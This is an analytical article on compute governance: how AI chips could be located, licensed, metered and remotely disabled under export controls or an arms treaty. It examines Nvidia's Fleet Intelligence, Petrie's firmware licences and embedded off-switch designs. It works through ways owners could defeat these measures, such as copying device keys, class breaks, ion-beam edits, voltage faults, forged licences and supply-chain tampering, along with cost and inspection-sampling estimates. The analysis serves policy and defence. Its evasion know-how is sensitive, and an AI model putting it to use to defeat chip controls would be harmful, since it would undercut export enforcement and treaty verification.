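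TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location in audits. It also says that the agent offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin, although the H100 can produce signed reports too. If so, owners of older chips would find it even easier to falsify their chips' location.

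Most smugglers would not need to break the agent. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, sends them on to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Such a company could refuse to install the agent, or remove it just before shipping the chips. Jacobs made the same objection in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, when the software was entirely optional.

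The new requirement should work better on cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. If one of them bought 10,000 GPUs and only 8,000 reported, Nvidia could ask to see the other 2,000 and stop further deliveries. This requires Nvidia to compare the reports with its sales records and act against a paying customer. That reliance on Nvidia is a good argument for CSET's independent operator.

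A Chinese company can also rent the chips without moving them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Fleet Intelligence would correctly locate it in Singapore in both cases. Commerce rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 are meant to prevent this, but enforcing them requires evidence about the cloud company's customers, which a location check does not provide.

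## The threat to chip licences and treaty verification

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but the chip still computes for whoever has it. An offline licence would stop the chip wherever it was once its allowance ran out. A cheating owner can fool a location check with a copied device key, but to run a chip beyond its licensed allowance, the owner has to forge a licence, falsify the chip's count of its work, or keep the chip running after it should have stopped.

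### A licence in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is for one chip, has its own number, and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or just under a week of use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Every AI chip can count cycles, and a more refined measure is unnecessary because the aim is only to switch chips on or off.

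Suppose the regulator sends chip 4,117 its licence number 12. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
2. It checks that the licence names chip 4,117 and that the allowance is a sensible number.
3. It checks that 12 is higher than the number of any licence it has already used.
4. It permanently records the number 12 and adds the allowance to its usage meter.
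5. It starts work, and the meter counts down with each cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Each part can fail in its own way:

| Part | How it can fail | Main defence | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The owner steals the regulator's key or loads firmware that skips the check | Several signatories, secure boot and rollback protection | All chips that accept the key or the firmware |
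| Device identity | The owner changes the stored identity, so that one licence works on many chips | An identity that is very hard to change | Every chip whose identity the owner can change |
| Licence number | The owner restores an old copy of the memory that lists used licences | A counter in fuses | One at a time |
| Usage meter | The owner interferes with the wires that carry the count | Several meters, with loss of the allowance if they disagree | One at a time |
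| Halt | The owner finds work that avoids the check, or disables the halt itself | A check tied to operations that every workload needs | All if the flaw is in the firmware; one if the owner rewires the chip |

The shortage of spare fuses limits how many licences a chip can use. If a chip has 100 spare fuse bits and uses one per licence, each licence has to last about 11 days to cover a working life of three years. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses its unused allowance when the power goes off. A chip that restarted every week would therefore run out of fuses in less than two years. Larger licences would not help, because the chip would still need a new one after every restart.

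Losing unused allowance when a chip is unplugged does have one advantage against smuggling. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, so the chip arrives with no allowance and needs a licence that somebody saved in advance.

Owners could save licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. If each licence lasts a week and the owner may hold four spares, a chip can keep working for up to five weeks after the last delivery. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. This again depends on the device key staying secret, because an owner who had copied it could forge those attestations and build up a larger reserve.

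A licence also works wherever the chip is, so a shell company in Malaysia could apply for licences and email them to a data centre in China. The regulator would not know which applications to refuse until it discovered, through a location check or an inspection, that the chips had moved.

### Ten thousand off-switches on one chip

A firmware licence depends on one meter and one decision to halt, so the owner has to defeat only one mechanism. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design for future chips that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that routes data.

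When the power comes on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a 128-bit random number and sends it to the regulator through the chip's owner. The regulator signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its circuits, increases its allowance, and then reduces the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls. Petrie uses this arrangement because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

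The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking ECDSA signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows just under 40,000 transistors for a whole block, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker normally has to find only one weakness. Petrie's design is meant to make the attacker bypass nearly every block, because the chip calculates wrongly if even a few blocks don't work. Suppose an owner could bypass a block with an ion beam in one minute and succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Each attempt would take a week, cost about $16,700 at $100 an hour for the machine, and nearly always ruin the chip.

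This calculation applies only if every block needs a separate attack, but identical blocks share the same design flaws. For example, if cold or a voltage change made all the random-number generators repeat the same numbers, the owner could reuse one old set of licences indefinitely. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several independently designed kinds of block, including some that use a counter instead of random numbers and some that use no cryptography. An owner might also find a way to run AI workloads on circuits that no block controls, so Petrie wants auditors to confirm that every path through the chip passes several blocks.

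Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block looks tight. Designers of smart cards and payment terminals have had to devote considerable space to glitch detectors, calculations that always take the same time, and masking, which mixes secret values with random ones to hide them from power measurements. The objection is only partly convincing, because a block that checks signatures holds only a public key and so has no secret key for a side channel to reveal. Masking would matter for the alternative blocks that store secret keys, and glitch detectors would matter for every block, since a fault could still make it accept a bad licence.

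The total transistor budget could also increase. If every block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5 per cent of an H100, and 2,000 would still fit in 0.5 per cent. A more basic reason for caution is that, according to Ansari, nobody has manufactured the blocks or tested them against physical attack.

The design also puts a heavy load on the regulator's signing system. Ten thousand chips with 10,000 blocks each would send it 100 million random numbers at every renewal. No person could examine them all, so an intruder's requests could easily go unnoticed. In the main version, a random number doesn't reveal which chip produced it, so a licensed data centre could submit numbers from smuggled chips elsewhere and leave its own chips idle. The regulator would still control how many chips ran, but not which ones. Including each block's identity in its number would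 prevent this.

### The price per chip

The attack's average cost per unlocked chip is *F*/*n* + *c*, where *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *n* is the number of chips unlocked, and *c* is the cost of repeating the attack on one more chip.

Consider two attacks with invented prices. A class break costs $5 million to develop and $50 per chip. Laboratory work costs $200,000 to develop and $5,000 per chip. The two cost the same when

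5,000,000 + 50*n* = 200,000 + 5,000*n*

which gives *n* = 4,800,000/4,950, or about 970 chips.

| Number of chips | Class break, per chip | Laboratory work, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,050 | $7,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,050 | $5,200 |
| 10,000 | $550 | $5,020 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $5,002 |

A smuggler with 100 chips would choose the laboratory attack, while an owner with 10,000 would pay for the class break. If someone publishes a class break, *F* falls to almost nothing for everyone else, and even the smuggler pays only $50 per chip.

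An attack is worthwhile if it costs less than an unlocked chip is worth. If an unlocked chip were worth $30,000 (also an invented figure), laboratory work at $5,000 per chip would not deter attackers. An attack that often ruined chips would be much less attractive. If half the chips were destroyed, the owner would lose another $30,000 chip for each one unlocked. Assuming failed attempts required as much laboratory spending as successful ones, each unlocked chip would then cost about $40,000.

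*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests giving each batch of chips a different licence key, which would make class breaks more expensive. If 100,000 chips came in 100 batches and every batch required a new $5 million attack, the class break would cost about $5,050 per chip instead of $100. The benefit would disappear if the regulator kept all 100 keys in the same security module and a thief copied them all at once.

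### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can look for altered chips by random sampling, much as they would for missing ones. If 1 per cent of a large stock is altered, inspecting 300 chips at random gives about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one altered chip.

Altered chips are harder to recognise than missing ones. If 1 per cent of chips have been altered and an inspector notices tampering only half the time, each inspection has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding an altered chip. The probability that 300 inspections find at least one is then 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the inspector noticed every case. Getting back to 95 per cent would take about 600 inspections. If the inspector notices only one case in ten, the probability for 300 inspections falls to 26 per cent.

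Sampling is much better at detecting widespread cheating than at detecting a few important alterations. If 10 per cent of chips are altered, 30 perfect inspections have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If an owner alters only 10 chips out of 100,000 to bridge two clusters, 300 such inspections have a 3 per cent chance.

All these figures assume that inspectors choose from a complete list of chips and that the owner cannot swap or repair any before the inspectors arrive. Three hundred clean inspections are good evidence that less than 1 per cent of the declared chips are altered, but they provide no evidence about undeclared chips, which inspectors have no chance of selecting.

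CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. When the inspectors visited, every chip was genuine and in the right place. Repeated visits could have revealed that the chips were gone. A licence that needed weekly renewal could then have stopped the chips from working, if the regulator had noticed they were missing and refused to renew it.

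### Companies, well-funded groups and states

Ansari divides evaders into companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Ansari argues that licence hardware should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and that tampering by a state should leave evidence inspectors can find.

A company that wants to avoid licence fees or reports would probably look for weak firmware checks or flaws in the licence software, or rearrange its work to look like something else. At the invented prices above, unlocking 1,000 chips from scratch would cost it about $5 million, but a published class break would reduce that to $50,000. A company with a large legitimate business has much to lose if it gets caught, so a 78 per cent chance of discovery should deter most such companies, if the inspectors really can recognise half of the alterations.

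The main threat considered in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock 10,000 chips or more. It could afford either the $5.5 million class break or the $50.2 million laboratory work. Ansari expects such groups to use power analysis and voltage faults, but only on selected chips. Because the project would not declare its chips, inspections of declared ones would never find them. The licence would have to work without support from inspections, so the quality of the hardware matters most against this kind of evader.

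Ansari argues that states could not scale up laboratory attacks because editing or probing thousands of chips individually is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". This is convincing if each chip needs 10,000 ion-beam edits, but less so for a cheaper attack, even one that has to be repeated by hand. If unlocking each chip cost $5,000, unlocking 100,000 would cost $500 million, a sixth of their value at $30,000 apiece. A voltage fault like the one on AMD's processors could be cheaper still, if it worked on an AI chip's licence check.

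A state whose spies stole the licence key could sign licences for every chip that accepted it, without touching the chips themselves. No one could replace a key built into the circuits of Petrie's security blocks. Dividing the key among several holders would make theft harder, but a state is the attacker best able to steal from several of them.

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious danger from states. Somebody who altered the design or the manufacturing process could, for example, make every security block accept a second public key. The blocks would pass ordinary tests because they would still accept genuine licences and reject random ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of chips to photograph their circuits. Examining one chip carefully enough would reveal a change made to the whole production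 run, but if the saboteur altered only 1 per cent of the chips, auditors would have to destroy about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one.

Tamper evidence would not expose either method, because a chip that runs on a forged licence is physically intact and its firmware is genuine. The regulator could have the chip report which licences it has used. If the regulator had issued licences up to number 40 and the chip reported number 57, someone else must have signed the later ones. A forger could avoid this mismatch by giving one forged licence a genuine number and a very large allowance of cycles. The chip's report should therefore include the total number of cycles it has accepted as well as the latest licence number.

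### Meters and workload reports under a treaty

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of their AI training runs. O'Gara and colleagues argue that the fear of falling behind a rival that cheats could push both states to race ahead, and that reliable evidence of compliance would reduce this fear. Each state would own the chips that the other wanted to check.

Workload attestation would give the most detailed evidence, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit or used certain data. It is also the easiest to undermine with methods that researchers have already demonstrated. A state that used TEE.fail could run a prohibited workload while its Intel processors appeared to report an approved one. Ansari also says that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet cover workloads spread over several GPUs. This may be out of date, since Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs,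 but that encryption would not fix the weakness in the CPU's memory.

A compute meter only has to report how much work a chip has done, so designers have less to protect. Ansari suggests using the counters in existing chips for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure for treaties. To hide a tenth of its computing, a state could alter a tenth of its chips so that they reported no work. Inspectors who checked thirty chips would then have a good chance of finding an altered one. With a firmware class break, the state could instead make every chip under-report by a tenth, and inspectors would find no physical damage.

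Inspectors can check some claims about training by repeating part of it. In a method that Ansari attributes to Yonadav Shavit, each chip's firmware regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model and records its hash. Inspectors later choose a stretch of the training, rerun it on computers that both sides trust, and compare the result with the next saved copy. These records are harder to fake than a meter reading because a false one would have to pass this comparison. Ansari notes that nobody has yet shown such a protocol to be both secure and efficient. The method also cannot reveal a training run that the owner never recorded.

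Evidence from outside the chips is valuable because a stolen key or altered firmware does not change it. Electricity use is the clearest example. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each draw 1 kilowatt when busy, including cooling, and almost nothing when idle. If the chips' internal meters show that they were busy half the time, the site should have used about 50 megawatts on average. An electricity meter showing an average of 90 megawatts would be strong evidence that the chips' reports were false. But 1,000 hidden chips would add only 1 megawatt, which inspectors could mistake for extra cooling in hot weather.

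Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would raise a false alarm. The readings work better when combined with data on network traffic and chip activity. Classifiers that used all three identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. Infrared images can help to find data centres that a state has not declared.

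Network monitoring is becoming less reliable as developers learn to train models with less communication. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest models are far bigger than these, so traffic between buildings may still reveal a frontier training run, but a treaty should not depend on network monitoring for long.

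The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar mixture of declarations, inspections, remote monitoring, environmental samples and satellite images, so a cheating state has to make all of these agree. Ansari finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty, including compute meters, repeated training and off-switches, are also the least developed. Ansari also cites an estimate that, once chip firms had developed on-chip mechanisms, the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspections, chip registers and power monitoring, with the chips' own reports as supporting evidence.

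A state that imports chips is unlikely to accept an off-switch that lets a rival government shut down its data centres. Inspections do not raise this political problem. The IAEA, for example, cannot remotely shut down a reactor. Requiring several governments to sign each licence would reduce the danger, but it would also let a group of them block a licence by refusing to sign.

### The dispute over kill switches

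Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., rejected kill switches in August 2025, as GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) reported. Reber argues in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that secure systems need several layers of protection, while a kill switch creates a single point of failure. He calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw that the user cannot control. His examples of what might stop working include medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale.

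NVIDIA does not discuss a stolen licence key, but it is a good test of the argument. A thief could use the key to stop chips from accepting new licences, as well as to switch chips on. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last. A thief who had also broken into a data centre's management software could install a forged licence with the highest possible number. The chip would then reject every later licence, because its counter can never go down. A designer could prevent this by making the chip accept only the next number in sequence. The thief might still use up the chip's fuses with a series of tiny licences, so the chip should also refuse licences below a minimum size.

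An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would cause wider damage, since all the chips that depended on it would stop as their licences expired. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, and licences that last for days, so that the regulator has time to recover. However, more backups mean more places from which the key could be stolen, and longer licences let smuggled chips run for longer. Petrie's security blocks also lose their allowance whenever the power fails, so a data centre that restarted while the regulator's server was down would have to wait for new licences even if its old ones had days left.

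CNAS had made the opposite case before Nvidia's post. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* argues that licences need neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door, and compares them to the product keys that unlock commercial software. It would apply them mainly to the data-centre chips already under export controls, so most of Reber's examples would be unaffected. CNAS accepts that the technology covered in its later paper can be designed well or badly. It gives the Clipper chip as a bad example and the security module in Apple's phones, which blocks unauthorised software and deters theft, as a good one.

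This answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about fragility. A buyer can know about a licence in advance, and an offline licence gives nobody access to the buyer's data. But a lost key could shut down data centres under a licence system, whereas Apple's module would not stop a million phones if Apple lost a key. Slowing a chip would do less damage than stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would be useless for training a large model but might keep some basic services running.

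### Representative Foster's licensing bill

No bill before Congress in early December 2026 appears to require such licences. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) lists four proposals that lawmakers were discussing, on congressional review of export rules, chip tracking, chipmaking equipment, and the rental of chips through overseas data centres. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act could help locate a diverted chip but would not disable it.

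According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. The public accounts do not cover who would issue the licences, how long they would last, or how well the chips would have to resist tampering.

A chip would reportedly have to verify its licence before it could connect. If this means connecting to a network, an owner could avoid the check by keeping a cluster offline. The plan that Reuters reported earlier would have prevented unlicensed chips from starting at all, which would close that gap unless the owner could defeat the check itself.
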